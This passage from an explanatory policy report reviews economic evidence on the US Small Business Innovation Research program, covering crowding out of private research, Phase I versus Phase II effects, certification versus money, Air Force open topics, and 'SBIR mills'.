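Myers and colleagues found that SBIR companies produced roughly three times more patents than startups backed by venture capital, but only 20 percent more "breakthrough" patents, meaning patents on ideas that were new at the time and that many later patents took up. A smaller share of the SBIR companies' patents were therefore breakthroughs. This is at most a hint that the typical SBIR patent is less important, because venture-backed companies may patent less readily and save the effort for their best ideas.

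### Who carried out the evaluations

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. The National Academies list Feldman and Stern as co-chairs of the National Science Foundation review, Cohen as director of its staff and Lanahan as a committee member. The foundation paid for the review under a contract; Congress requires agencies with large SBIR programs to commission these reviews. The matched companies came from earlier research by Lanahan and colleagues. A member of the Energy review's committee and one of that review's consultants carried out the spillover study.

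None of this makes the results wrong, and the reviews include several findings that are unfavorable to the program. This matters more for the 2026 article by Cohen, Feldman and Stern in Issues in Science and Technology, which summarizes reviews that all three took part in. They cite the R01 comparison and the three-to-one spillover ratio as evidence that SBIR works. They do not mention that, after the NIH committee accounted for growth potential, companies that won with their first application did no better than companies that lost.

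## Whether the awards cause research that would not have happened

Even excellent research funded by an award might have happened without it, because the company could have used its own money or an investor's. Economists call this crowding out, and the two best-known studies of it in SBIR reached very different conclusions. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that awards replaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that an early award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, which is money from funds that buy shares in young companies.

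### What an award adds

For a single company, additionality is the change in total research spending for each dollar of the award:

additionality = (research spending with the award − research spending without it) ÷ award

Research spending here includes the award. Suppose a company plans to spend $500,000 of its own and its investors' money on research and then wins a $150,000 award.

| Case | Private spending after the award | Total spending | Additionality |
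|---|---|---|---|
| Full crowding out | $350,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Partial crowding out | $425,000 | $575,000 | 0.5 |
| No effect on private spending | $500,000 | $650,000 | 1 |
| Crowding in | $605,000 | $755,000 | 1.7 |

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has estimated an average additionality of 1.7 for government research money that goes to companies, according to ITIF (2020), a think tank that argues against the idea of crowding out. In *Effects of Government R&D on Private R&D Investment and Productivity*, Levy and Terleckyj (1983) estimated that each dollar of government contract research in industry led to another 27 cents of private research, an additionality of 1.27. Neither estimate is specific to small companies.

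SBIR money comes out of existing research budgets, so the set-aside raises total research spending only if the reserved dollars have higher additionality than the dollars they displace. Even an additionality of 1 would not guarantee an increase. University scientists seldom have much private money to withdraw, so their grants probably have an additionality fairly close to 1. If so, an SBIR award with full crowding out reduces total research by about the amount of the award. None of the studies below compares SBIR awards with the research they displace. They measure only how an award affects the company that wins it.

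The ratio also depends on when one measures it. Suppose a startup has $600,000 in the bank and spends $50,000 a month on research. It wins $150,000 and keeps spending at the same rate. In the first year it spends $600,000 on research, as it would have without the award, so a researcher looking only at that year finds full crowding out. But the company can now keep going for fifteen months instead of twelve, and it may get its device to work in the extra three. Lerner (1996), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, argued that for this reason crowding out may be the wrong question to ask about small companies short of cash. That seems right for a startup about to run out of money, but not for a company with plenty.

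Most small companies don't publish their research spending, so researchers usually have to look at growth, patents or outside investment and infer from those whether the award made a difference.

### Comparisons with companies that did not win

Comparing winners with companies that never applied tends to overstate the awards' effect, as it probably did in the National Science Foundation review. Applying to the Department of Energy can take one or two employees two months of full-time work, according to interviews reported in Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*. Few companies would go to that trouble without a promising project. The comparison can also understate the effect, because startups with good offers from investors may not bother to apply, so more of the applicants are companies that investors have turned down.

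Lerner's study of the program's first winners has this problem, although he took care to reduce it. He followed 541 companies that won Phase II awards, then worth up to $500,000, in the first three rounds, and compared them with 594 that did not. He picked 300 of the 594 from a directory of technology companies to match the winners in industry and number of employees. The other 294 had won a Phase I award but no Phase II award.

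| Change from 1985 to 1995 | Phase II winners | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in annual sales | +$5.1 million | +$1.8 million |
| Average change in employees | +26 | +5 |
| Median change in employees | −1 | −2 |
| Average change in employees, zip codes with early-stage venture capital | +47 | −5 |
| Average change in employees, other zip codes | +13 | +10 |

On average, the winners did much better than the comparison companies, but most of the gap comes from the more successful companies. The median winner lost one employee in ten years, and the median comparison company lost two. At the 90th percentile, winners added 66 employees and comparison companies added 31.

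The advantage was also confined to places where venture capitalists were already investing in young companies. More than 60 percent of the winners that Lerner could track were located elsewhere, and they did not grow significantly faster than the comparison companies. In the published version, Lerner (1999) added that winning several awards did not improve a company's performance.

Even in the favored zip codes, the awards may not have caused the growth. Before 1986 the winners were already a little more likely to have venture capital (10 percent against 7) and to be in California or Massachusetts (35 percent against 26). Lerner tried to rule out that agencies had simply picked better companies. Only 12 percent of Phase I applicants won in those years, so if picking explained the growth, companies that won only Phase I should also have grown quickly. They added six employees on average, while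 the directory companies added four. Lerner took this as a sign that the larger sum mattered.

However, agencies rejected half of the companies that applied for Phase II. The companies with only a Phase I award therefore included many rejected applicants, and probably others whose idea had failed in the feasibility study. These companies would likely grow slowly even if Phase II money had no effect.

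Lerner also checked, more convincingly, whether winners grew because they got to know federal officials and went on to sell to the government. He looked separately at awards from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, which rarely buy what they fund. Phase II winners from these agencies added 33 employees, compared with two for Phase I winners, so later government contracts don't seem to explain the gap.

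### Crowding out among publicly traded companies

Wallsten came closest to measuring whether the awards led to additional research, because he looked at what companies spent on research. He found that companies that had more employees and did more research won more awards. A simple comparison would therefore show research spending rising with awards even if the awards had no effect.

He dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much award money a company receives but has no other link to how much it spends on research. His instrument was the amount of SBIR money available for the kind of research a company did. Suppose two companies are similar, except that one works on lasers and the other on sensors, and agencies have $30 million for laser awards and $10 million for sensor awards. The laser company will probably win more, although it is no better.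 If its own research spending then falls relative to the sensor company's, the award money is the likely reason.

Wallsten estimated that each dollar of awards reduced a company's own research spending by about a dollar, leaving its total research spending roughly unchanged. He also found no effect on employment.

The main problem with the instrument is that the set-aside makes an agency's SBIR budget a percentage of its outside research budget, so when SBIR money for lasers grows, ordinary laser contracts probably grow too. If those contracts also replaced companies' own spending, the estimate wrongly attributes some of that effect to SBIR. If they instead encouraged companies to invest more in lasers, SBIR crowded out even more company spending than Wallsten estimated.

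The bigger limitation is that private companies, unlike publicly traded ones, do not have to report their research spending, which restricted the companies Wallsten could study. Lerner, citing an early version of Wallsten's work, described the result as being about publicly traded award winners. Only 2 percent of the companies in Lerner's own study were publicly traded when they won their first award. Publicly traded companies can sell shares on a stock exchange, so they have other ways to pay for a good project, and crowding out is more likely among them than among almost any other companies in the program.

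Such a company may still try the government first, because a subsidy often costs it less than other capital, as the Cato Institute points out in a critique of federal technology programs. The agency then has to work out which proposals would attract no private money. SBIR's rules are little help, since a private investor's commitment counts in a Phase II applicant's favor.

### First awards from the Department of Energy

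The Department of Energy ranks the applicants in each competition and keeps the losers' names secret. Howell could use the full lists, which earlier researchers lacked, because she worked at the department without pay. Her draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), explains how the ranking works.

Each year the department announces a series of narrow competitions, such as one for solar-powered water desalination. About ten companies enter each competition and one or two win. Three outside experts review every proposal, and an official ranks the applicants using the reviews and some personal judgment. The official sends the ranking to a separate SBIR office, which decides how many awards to make. Because the official doesn't know where the cutoff will fall, he or she can't easily move a favorite from just below it to just above it. This makes the rankings well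 suited to regression discontinuity.

Howell used about 5,000 applications made from 1995 to 2013 to two of the department's offices, one for fossil energy and one for renewables and efficiency. Her main estimates exclude companies that had already won an award from either office. Companies just above and just below the cutoff looked similar in age, patents and venture capital before the decision.

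A Phase I award of $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent, and most of the increase came within two years. The main estimates of the effect range from 7 to 14 percentage points, and one version that fits separate trend lines to winners and losers reaches 23. Some imprecision is unavoidable because, with only ten companies in a competition, neighbors in the ranking can differ more than neighbors on a 100-point scale would.

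Winners were also more likely to have sold something, at 63 percent compared with 52 percent. That figure is weaker evidence because Howell didn't know when the sales began, and some may have come before the award. Her 2019 report for the department used dated Census Bureau records and found that a Phase I award left companies with about 15 percent more revenue and 19 percent more employees than they would otherwise have had.

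Award winners fairly clearly patented more than losers, and the effect was large, but its exact size is much less certain. Howell weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. On that measure, winners had about 2.5 times as many patents as losers in one statistical model and about 30 percent more in another.

If awards help because companies can't raise money elsewhere, they should help most where money is hardest to raise. This is mostly what Howell found:

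- The award added 14 percentage points to the chance of venture capital for companies under ten years old, and 5 points for older ones.
- It added 18 points in newer fields such as solar, wind and geothermal power, and 7 points in established ones such as oil, gas and coal.
- It added less in periods when venture capitalists were making more deals nationwide.

The award helped companies more in cities that already had a lot of venture capital, where one would expect them to need it least. Howell called this a puzzle, and it resembles Lerner's finding about zip codes. A simple explanation may be that in a city where almost no company ever gets venture capital, an award could help a company in many ways without changing whether it gets venture capital.

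Howell did not observe research spending, so her results can't be put straight into the formula, but they allow a rough estimate of how much private money an award brings in. If an award adds 9 percentage points to the chance of a venture capital deal, the extra deals need to average about $1.7 million for each $150,000 award to bring in another $150,000. Lerner and Kegler report in *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program* that the average financing round for a startup was $3.2 million in 1996. At that size, an award would bring in $288,000 on average, or almost two dollars for each dollar of public money.

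The awards almost certainly caused less additional research than this suggests. Companies spend venture capital on sales staff and factories as well as research, and some of the money may otherwise have gone to other startups. Howell tested whether winners took investment from losing applicants. The online appendix to *Financing Innovation* reports that losers did no worse in competitions with more winners. But she could not test whether the money came from companies that never applied. If venture capitalists had a fixed amount to invest in energy, most of the money would have to come from those companies.

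To estimate whether private investors would have funded these companies themselves, Howell also projected how many winners would go public or be sold, and at what price. To earn 30 percent a year on a sum equal to the grants, an investor would have had to own 46 percent of every company. She considered that stake far too large for so small an investment, since it would leave the founders with little reason to work hard. The calculation relies on sale prices for only a handful of companies, but it suggests that many of the projects would not have found a private backer.

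### Phase II and repeat winners

The larger Phase II award seems to do much less than Phase I. Howell found no significant effect on revenue, employment or wages, and in an earlier draft she found none on venture capital. Phase II roughly doubled citation-weighted patents, or raised them by about 40 percent when she estimated both phases together. Because a Phase II award was worth up to $1 million, even a doubling is a poor return per dollar compared with Phase I.

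This is troubling for the program as a whole, because more than three-quarters of SBIR money goes to Phase II. Howell calculated that the $112 million the department spent on 111 Phase II awards in 2012 would have paid for about 750 more Phase I awards. She did not recommend moving the money, because some companies apply for Phase I only because Phase II might follow, and the department would have had to fund many lower-ranked applicants.

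The Phase II evidence is also weaker. Too few companies compete in each round for Howell to compare those near the cutoff, so she compared all winners with all losers. If the department picks the better companies, this should make Phase II look more useful than it is. But the companies that apply are an unusual group, because 37 percent of Phase I winners never apply.

Howell interviewed companies and officials and found several reasons why some Phase I winners did not apply for Phase II. Some had sold more than half their shares to an investor and no longer qualified. Others had changed their plans, or had raised money and no longer thought the paperwork worthwhile. In some cases the feasibility study had probably failed. Of the winners that did not apply, 19 percent had raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 8 percent of those that applied.

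So the companies that investors liked most, and those whose ideas had clearly failed, are underrepresented among Phase II applicants. A disappointing result for the remaining group suggests that Phase II often reaches companies after the most valuable step, or after investors have considered them and decided not to invest. It doesn't show that a $1 million award would be useless to a company that still had to prove its technology.

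The effect of Phase I also fades as a company wins more awards. Each earlier award from the Department of Energy reduced the effect on citation-weighted patents by about 20 percent. Productive research should lead to patents even at companies that do contract research and have no interest in venture capital or sales, so the presence of such companies does not easily explain the decline. The effect on venture capital fades more slowly. In Howell's appendix, an award raised the chance of getting venture capital by 12 percentage points for a company with an average record at other agencies, and by about 4 points less for a company with 100 more past awards.

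Howell wrote in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a 2022 summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that awards did not crowd out private money on average but seemed to do so among larger companies that win many awards.

### Money or endorsement

An award might help a company by paying for work, and also by showing investors that government experts liked the idea. An investor who can't judge a new battery chemistry might value the opinion of people who can. Economists call this second effect certification. If awards help mainly through certification, the government could achieve much the same result by handing out certificates, which cost almost nothing.

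Lerner concluded that certification was important. His strongest evidence was that companies with several awards benefited no more than companies with one. If the money caused the benefit, a second $500,000 should help about as much as the first, whereas investors learn little from a second endorsement. Lerner also counted at least 103 press releases about SBIR awards in one year, which suggests that companies expected the awards to impress people.

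Howell disagreed, partly because of the rankings. If the department could tell good companies from bad ones, its top-ranked winners should have done better than winners just above the cutoff. They did not, and higher-ranked losers did no better than lower-ranked ones. Sensible investors should not be impressed by an award that gives them no information about quality. Phase II, a second endorsement, had no visible effect on venture capital. Howell also interviewed about thirty investors, and nearly all dismissed the idea. One, Matthew Nordan of the venture firm Venrock, called the awards "completely immaterial" unless they gave a company time to prove its concept.

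The amount of money also seemed to matter. The department raised Phase I awards from $100,000 in 2008–09 to $150,000 in 2010–11, and the effect on venture capital rose from 9 to 18 percentage points. The endorsement was the same in both periods. But venture capital was scarcer after the financial crisis, which could account for part of the increase.

Howell thinks Phase I works because it pays for a prototype. A Seattle company called Oscilla Power, for example, had a way to generate electricity from ocean waves with no moving parts. It won a Phase I award in May 2011, used it for modeling and prototype tests, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the test results had helped and the endorsement had not. If cash alone were enough, a $1 million Phase II award should have done more than a $150,000 Phase I award. A prototype can settle an investor's doubts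 only once, which would also explain why later awards do less. Lerner's evidence on repeat awards therefore fits her account about as well as his.

Her argument from the rankings has a gap. Losers' names are secret, so an investor can't tell a losing applicant from a company that never applied. Winning shows that a company was serious enough to apply and good enough to compete. If applicants are better than the average energy startup, an award is a good sign about a company even if the department's ranking is no better than chance. The rankings also had some predictive value, since in the 2019 report higher-ranked losers went on to patent more than lower-ranked ones.

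### A test with endorsements but no money

The European Union's SME Instrument, a program modeled on SBIR, allows a more direct test. It offered small companies up to €2.5 million and gave some an endorsement but no money. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) studied 14,904 applications to the program from 2014 to 2017, of which 719 won grants.

Four experts independently scored each proposal, and a proposal needed 12 points out of 15 to qualify. The program funded the best qualifying proposals until the budget ran out. The other qualifying companies, about a third of all applicants, received a "Seal of Excellence" to show to other investors.

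The grants raised the chance of outside equity investment by 7 to 12 percentage points for companies near the cutoff, while the average chance for all applicants was 4 percent. They also raised citation-weighted patents by 15 to 31 percent and employment by 24 to 33 percent. Younger and smaller companies benefited more, as in Howell's study.

The Seal had almost no effect. Companies that earned it did no better than companies that had just missed the quality threshold, except in revenue, and that difference disappeared when Santoleri and colleagues compared a different range of applicants. Companies with a grant did clearly better than those with only a Seal.

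This is the best evidence that the money matters more than the endorsement. The Seal publicly identified companies as strong applicants, so the result largely fills the gap in Howell's argument. It isn't quite conclusive, because an investor might see the Seal as a consolation prize, and Santoleri and colleagues accept that a grant may send a stronger signal. *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect* (Levratto and Quignon, 2021) found that small proof-of-concept grants in a European program helped companies borrow, and suggested that lenders took the grants as a sign of quality. But those companies had also received money, so lenders may have been reacting to what the companies did with it.

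Santoleri and colleagues had no figures for research spending either, so they looked at investment of all kinds. It rose sharply, especially in intangible assets such as software and patents. Some of the increase may be automatic, since a grant usually covered only 70 percent of a project and the company had to fund the rest. For the average grant of €1.6 million, the company's share would be about €690,000. If the company would have spent that money on research anyway, each euro of grant added at most one euro of research spending.

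The European results are the reverse of Howell's in one respect. The large grants worked, while an earlier version of the study found no effect from the program's €50,000 proof-of-concept grants. Those grants may have been too small to pay for a convincing prototype. European companies could also apply for a large grant straight away, so the applicants for large grants still included companies that had yet to prove themselves to investors. The size of an award may matter less than whether the company has already done the work that investors want to see.

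### Why Wallsten and Howell disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things, and on this point both could be right about the same company. Suppose a company wins $150,000, spends it on a prototype it had planned to build anyway, and keeps in the bank the $150,000 of its own that it would have spent. Its research spending that year hasn't changed, so Wallsten's method finds full crowding out. The next year it still has enough cash to hold out for a good offer, and it raises venture capital.

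Their methods also measure different things. Wallsten's instrument measures the effect of making more money available in a whole field, and the estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else in the field changed. Howell compared companies within the same competition, which requires much weaker assumptions, so her estimate is more trustworthy for the companies she studied.

The difference in period may not explain why Wallsten and Howell found different effects. Wallsten's data come from the program's first decade and most of Howell's from much later. By Lerner's figures, venture capital funds held about $12 billion in 1983 and $39 billion in 1992, and the industry grew much larger after that. If awards matter most when private money is scarce, they should have had more effect in Wallsten's period than in Howell's. Energy may be an exception, since its startups need more money and time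 than the software companies that venture capitalists tend to prefer.

The choice of agency therefore matters. Howell's results cover two offices of the Department of Energy, which rarely buys the technology it funds, so the winners need outside investors or customers. The Department of Defense runs a much larger program and often specifies the technology it wants. In later work on the Air Force, Howell and three colleagues found that winning an award with such a specification had no measurable effect on venture capital or patents.

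The type of company probably explains most of the difference. Wallsten found crowding out among publicly traded companies, while Howell's main results come from first-time winners in a pool of applicants with a median age of six years. Her results are closer to his for companies more like those he studied. The effect on venture capital was only 5 percentage points for companies at least ten years old, and she saw signs of crowding out among larger companies with many awards.

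If that is right, SBIR's additionality depends on how each agency divides its awards between young and established companies. Suppose that each dollar awarded to a young company produces $1.50 of extra research and each dollar awarded to an established one produces none. An agency that meets its quota by giving 70 percent of the money to young companies gets $1.05 of extra research per dollar, while one that meets the same quota by giving them 30 percent gets 45 cents.

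## Who chooses the research question

An agency also influences the research it gets from SBIR by how it words its calls for proposals. For most of the program's history, the Air Force told companies what it wanted them to make. In separate calls, it asked for an affordable conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft, safe lithium-ion batteries for intercontinental missiles, and a game-theory model of cyberattacks. In conventional topics like these, the agency defines the need and companies compete to meet it, whereas in an open topic the company proposes both the need and the solution.

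The corrosion sensor in the earlier example began with a conventional topic, because the Navy had published a call for such a sensor. Under an open topic, the company would have had to discover on its own that Navy crews struggle to detect corrosion under paint. But a company with a device that nobody in the Navy had thought of could also have applied.

The Air Force issued its first open topic in May 2018, when officials worried that SBIR was producing too little that the military or anyone else could use. The call invited products with both civilian and military uses without specifying a technology, and it allowed ideas that "may fall outside the Air Force's current fields of focus."

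### Two competitions in one agency

The Air Force kept issuing conventional topics alongside the open ones, so *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) could compare the two within a single agency. Its main sample is 2,283 companies, each appearing once, that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

| | Conventional | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Competitions | 328 | 6 |
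| Companies in the main sample | 1,227 | 1,056 |
| Average applicants per competition | 14 | 275 |
| Applicants per winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Phase I award | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Time to do the work | 9 months | 3 months |
| Companies that already had venture capital | 2.3 percent | 9.7 percent |
| Companies that already had a defense contract | 15.8 percent | 11.3 percent |

The review process was the same for both. Government evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the highest totals until that competition's money ran out. One evaluator could not easily get a favorite funded. For 81 percent of applicants, at least one of the three scores conflicted with the final decision, as when a losing company's team scored higher than a winner's.

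This allowed Howell and colleagues to use regression discontinuity, with both kinds of competition in one model. Leaving out the controls for each company's competition, score and rank, the model is:

change in the chance of an outcome = a × (won an award) + b × (won an award in an open topic)

The effect of a conventional award is a, and the effect of an open award is a + b. For later defense contracts, a was −8.6 percentage points and b was 20.0, so an open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 points. The table gives results for all five outcomes, which Howell and colleagues followed until January 2023.

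| Outcome after the award decision | Average for all applicants | Effect of a conventional award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | 16.6 percent | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2 percent | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| Patent | 11.2 percent | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6 percent | −1.4 points | +7.0 points |
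| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1 percent | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

An open award raised the chance of a defense contract by 69 percent, of venture capital by 128 percent and of a patent by 79 percent, relative to the average for each outcome. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these, although they paid three times as much.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The effect of an open award on defense contracts could plausibly be from 2 to 21 points, and the gap between open and conventional awards from 1 to 39. Part of the gap comes from the negative estimates for conventional awards. For patents, these estimates account for about half of the gap, but the evidence that a conventional award makes a company less likely to patent is weak.

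All the evidence on open awards comes from six competitions, which is few for a method that relies on comparisons within each one. Howell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the two ranks on each side of the cutoff, using a statistical test designed for small samples. Open awards still did better on all four outcomes the Air Force wanted to improve, although the results for contracts and patents were borderline.

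If the main estimates are right, open awards were cheap for what they achieved. Each Phase I award was $50,000, which works out to about $440,000 of Phase I money for every additional company that later won an ordinary defense contract. The full cost to the Air Force was higher because many winners also received Phase II money, and the prospect of that money may have helped make Phase I useful.

### Lock-in

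Conventional awards did clearly help companies win more SBIR awards. Howell and colleagues call this effect lock-in. An award makes further awards more likely, even for a company that is no better than a competitor that just missed the cutoff. They counted companies with at least two later awards, which is sensible because a Phase I winner's only later award could be for Phase II of the same project.

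In the main sample, the increase of 9.3 points was roughly three times the average but only weakly statistically significant. The evidence for lock-in is stronger in the older data. Among 14,743 conventional proposals from 2003 to 2016, winning raised the probability of at least two more SBIR awards by 5.7 points, a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the older data, from before open topics existed, conventional awards also did not increase defense contracts, venture capital or patents. This helps rule out the possibility that conventional topics did poorly because open topics had drawn away the best companies. For defense contracts, the estimate is precise enough to exclude a gain of more than about one percentage point. However, the sample includes companies that applied many times. A company that lost one competition may have won the next, which would make the effect of any single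 award look smaller than it was.

Open topics may have avoided lock-in partly because they were new. Howell and colleagues found that almost none of the 2020 applicants in open topics had won an Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about 40 percent of the 2019 applicants in conventional topics. But open topics were only two years old at the time, and companies that specialize in SBIR would have needed time to adapt to them.

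### Better questions or different companies

Open topics attracted more startups with private investors and more companies from places like Silicon Valley. If that is the only reason open awards did better, the Air Force could keep specifying what it wants and recruit different applicants. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

Controlling for each company's age, number of employees and field of technology reduced the advantage of open awards over conventional ones only slightly, from 20.0 to 18.6 points for defense contracts and from 12.4 to 10.9 for venture capital. An algorithm identified the field by sorting proposals into 25 groups according to the words in their summaries.

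Controls should hardly affect the estimates, as Howell and colleagues acknowledge, because the estimates already compare winners with losers in the same competition. Finding that controls make little difference is therefore less informative than it looks. The more important question is whether an award does more for a startup than for an established company, and answering it requires estimating the effects separately for each group.

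Howell and colleagues also did this, dividing the companies at the median age of four years. The advantage of open awards in winning defense contracts was 29 points among older companies and 16 among younger ones, so startups do not explain that result. They probably do explain the result for venture capital, where the advantage was 22 points among younger companies and almost zero among older ones. Estimates for half the sample are imprecise, but this pattern is expected, since venture capitalists seldom invest in engineering firms that have done contract research for fifteen years.

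A better test uses the conventional topics alone, because some were much less specific than others. Howell and colleagues measured specificity by how much the proposals in each competition differed from one another, since companies given little choice will propose similar projects. One of the most specific topics was modifying a model of landing gear fatigue. One of the least specific was a wearable device to detect chemical hazards, which a company could build in many ways.

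The companies that applied to the broader third of topics were very similar to the other applicants in age, size, patents and earlier contracts. But the effect of winning on a company's chance of a later patent was 7.4 percentage points higher in the broader topics than in the narrower ones, and the patents were also more likely to be original and widely cited. Nearly half of that difference arose because winners in the narrower topics patented less than losers did. The difference for defense contracts was weaker and was no longer statistically significant with controls, and there was no difference for venture capital.

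A call for a wearable chemical detector still names a need, so this test suggests that an agency can get some of the benefit of openness by describing the problem and leaving the solution to the companies. Howell and colleagues think this may also help explain the better results Howell found at the Department of Energy, whose topics often cover a whole area such as geothermal energy.

The remaining test covers 507 companies that had applied to conventional topics before 2018 and later applied to an open one. These were mostly established businesses, with 46 employees on average, and more than half had already won SBIR awards. Winning an open award raised their chance of a defense contract by 16.4 percentage points and of an original patent by 9.1 points. The effects on venture capital and on patents of any kind were positive but only weakly significant.

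So open awards can help traditional SBIR companies too, but it is harder to say whether they help these companies more than conventional awards do. The comparable estimate for the effect of conventional awards on defense contracts is a loss of 28 points, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a gain of 15. The companies may also have submitted different projects to the two competitions, answering the Air Force's question in one and proposing their own best idea in the other. That would not undermine the case for open topics, since their purpose is to draw out those ideas.

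Howell and colleagues also calculated that, under the most conservative assumptions, unmeasured differences between applicants could account for about half of the advantage in defense contracts and venture capital.

### How $50,000 could make a difference

Under an open Phase I award, a company has three months to find a part of the Air Force that might buy its product, and it delivers a report on whether the idea is feasible. The award pays for little else, so Howell's explanation for the Energy Department results, that a small award pays for a prototype, can't apply here.

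Howell and colleagues suggest instead that the company gains evidence of a customer. The Air Force may not know at first that the technology exists or that it has a use for it, but by the end of the project somebody there does. The company can then pursue larger contracts and show investors that a very big buyer is interested. About half of the later defense contracts came from outside the Air Force, so the evidence seems to have helped with other parts of the military too.

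Howell and colleagues distinguish this from an endorsement, because the company has to do work to show that its technology is useful. The distinction seems thin, since an investor mostly learns from the report that a government office likes the product. Still, investors find an office that might buy the product more persuasive than a panel of experts who never will, which may be why the European Union's Seal of Excellence achieved so little. The amount of cash doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the effects were about the same in a round where the Air Force paid $75,000 instead of $50,000.

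The prospect of a Phase II award, worth about $830,000 on average, may also have attracted investors. In later rounds the Air Force offered to match outside money in Phase II, which gave winners another reason to raise it. But open awards increased venture capital even when no match was available.

### The case for specifying the technology

The main argument for conventional topics is that agencies know of needs that aren't visible in the market, such as aircraft paint that has to be replaced. Myers and colleagues make this argument for SBIR as a whole. Some agencies use SBIR to develop technology for themselves, such as a system for tracking objects in space, and can specify fairly precisely what it has to do. As Howell and colleagues point out, open calls can also produce many proposals that are no use to the agency, and reviewers have to read them all.

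Conventional topics have had successes too. Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a $149,000 conventional award in September 2016 to work on gimbals (pivoting mounts), and the Air Force gave it a $7.5 million contract for them in February 2018.

In the Air Force results, companies that apply to conventional topics patent a lot, but the awards don't seem to be the reason. After accounting for their scores, the losers patent at least as much as the winners. This undercuts another argument made by defenders of conventional topics, who point to the large number of patents that SBIR companies hold.

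A stronger defense is that Howell and colleagues measured the wrong outcomes. They used venture capital as a measure partly because Air Force leaders regard commercial innovation as an early sign of success, on the theory that a strong American technology industry will eventually strengthen the military. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a particular investment has any military value. A company that raises $20 million to sell drones to farmers counts as a success by this measure, while one that solves the Air Force's paint problem and has no other customers does not.

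Defense contracts are a better measure, but an imperfect one. Howell and colleagues counted any contract outside SBIR worth at least $50,000, whether or not it involved the technology that the award had funded. They could not match contracts to projects because the contract records do not describe the work in enough detail. In one of their examples, Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract two months later. That is very little time for the award to have led to the contract.

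Comparing winners with near-losers should remove most of this problem, since companies just below the cutoff also had other business with the military. But the comparison can't show whether anyone used what the Air Force had funded. The data also seem to cover only direct contracts with the Department of Defense. If a company sells its new coating to Boeing, which puts it on an aircraft, the sale probably doesn't count. The data could therefore understate the benefit of conventional topics, which are more likely to produce parts for existing systems.

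A fairer test of the paint topic would be whether the Air Force found a replacement for its silver paint, and how much the replacement was worth. No such evidence exists for the program as a whole. Even so, conventional topics should have an advantage when judged by defense contracts, because the Air Force chose the technologies itself and presumably wanted them. Winners should therefore have been more likely than losers to sell to the Air Force afterwards, but they don't appear to have been.

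Two of the researchers also had ties to the military. Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid employee of the Department of Defense to carry out the study. The Air Force had reasons to want its reform to look good, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis from scratch because the names and scores of losing applicants are secret. But the study's design leaves little room for favoritism, and its unflattering results for conventional topics are also about the Air Force's own program.

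### The spread of open topics

Congress extended the Air Force's experiment across the Department of Defense. The SBIR and STTR Extension Act of 2022 required every part of the department with an SBIR program to issue at least one open topic a year, starting in fiscal 2023. The Air Force was aiming to put 80 percent of its SBIR budget into open topics.

Across all agencies, open topics accounted for 36 percent of SBIR and STTR awards in 2019 and about half in 2023. In September 2026, GAO reported that agencies had divided $4.4 billion almost equally between open topics and other topics in fiscal 2024. The share varied widely between agencies in fiscal 2023, according to GAO.

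| Agencies | SBIR and STTR awards, fiscal 2023 | Share from open topics |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, Commerce, Education, National Science Foundation | $286 million | 100 percent |
| Health and Human Services | $1,350 million | 70 percent |
| Defense | $2,323 million | 39 percent |
| Energy | $306 million | 7 percent |
| NASA, Homeland Security, Transportation, Environmental Protection Agency | $218 million | 0 percent |

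Whether an agency specifies the research question largely depends on who will use the results. The National Science Foundation rarely buys what it funds, so it has little reason to specify a product, whereas NASA often needs a particular piece of equipment. The Defense Department falls between the two. Open topics accounted for about 30 percent of its awards in 2022 and about 40 percent in 2023, when the new law took effect.

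These figures depend on the agencies' own labels, which are unreliable. Neither the law nor the Small Business Administration's directive defines an open topic. GAO staff removed the labels from 507 defense topics and scored how narrowly each defined the need and the solution. At five of the 12 defense offices, the "open" topics were no broader than the conventional ones. The Department of Defense had told its offices to issue open topics but had not explained how these should differ from conventional ones, so the five may have misunderstood the requirement rather than evaded it.

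Some broad calls are also mislabeled as conventional. At three other agencies, more than a third of the calls labeled conventional were as broad as calls labeled open elsewhere. The official split between open and conventional topics is therefore a poor guide to how much of the money goes to broad questions, which matters if breadth is what makes an award useful, as the Air Force results suggest.

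## Grant mills and firms that win many awards

A few companies have won hundreds of SBIR awards each. The biggest winner received 738 SBIR and STTR awards between 2011 and 2020, worth $331 million, according to GAO. Critics call such companies "SBIR mills" and say they live on research awards without producing anything that people use. Howell and colleagues found that winning one conventional Air Force award makes a company more likely to win others, which helps explain how a company could collect so many but doesn't show whether its work is good.

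### What makes a company a mill

Schönander (2026), in *Reauthorizing the Small Business Innovation Research Program Isn't Enough*, describes mills as companies that take part in SBIR for years, sometimes decades, but earn very little from private customers or other government contracts. A mill therefore has many awards, depends on them for its income, and produces little that anyone uses, but a company can easily fit one part of this description and not the others. Schönander reports that SBIR provided 56 percent of revenue, on average, for multiple-award winners at the Department of Defense between 2010 and 2025. The average multiple-award winner thus earned 44 percent of its revenue elsewhere, which is too much to fit the description of a mill.

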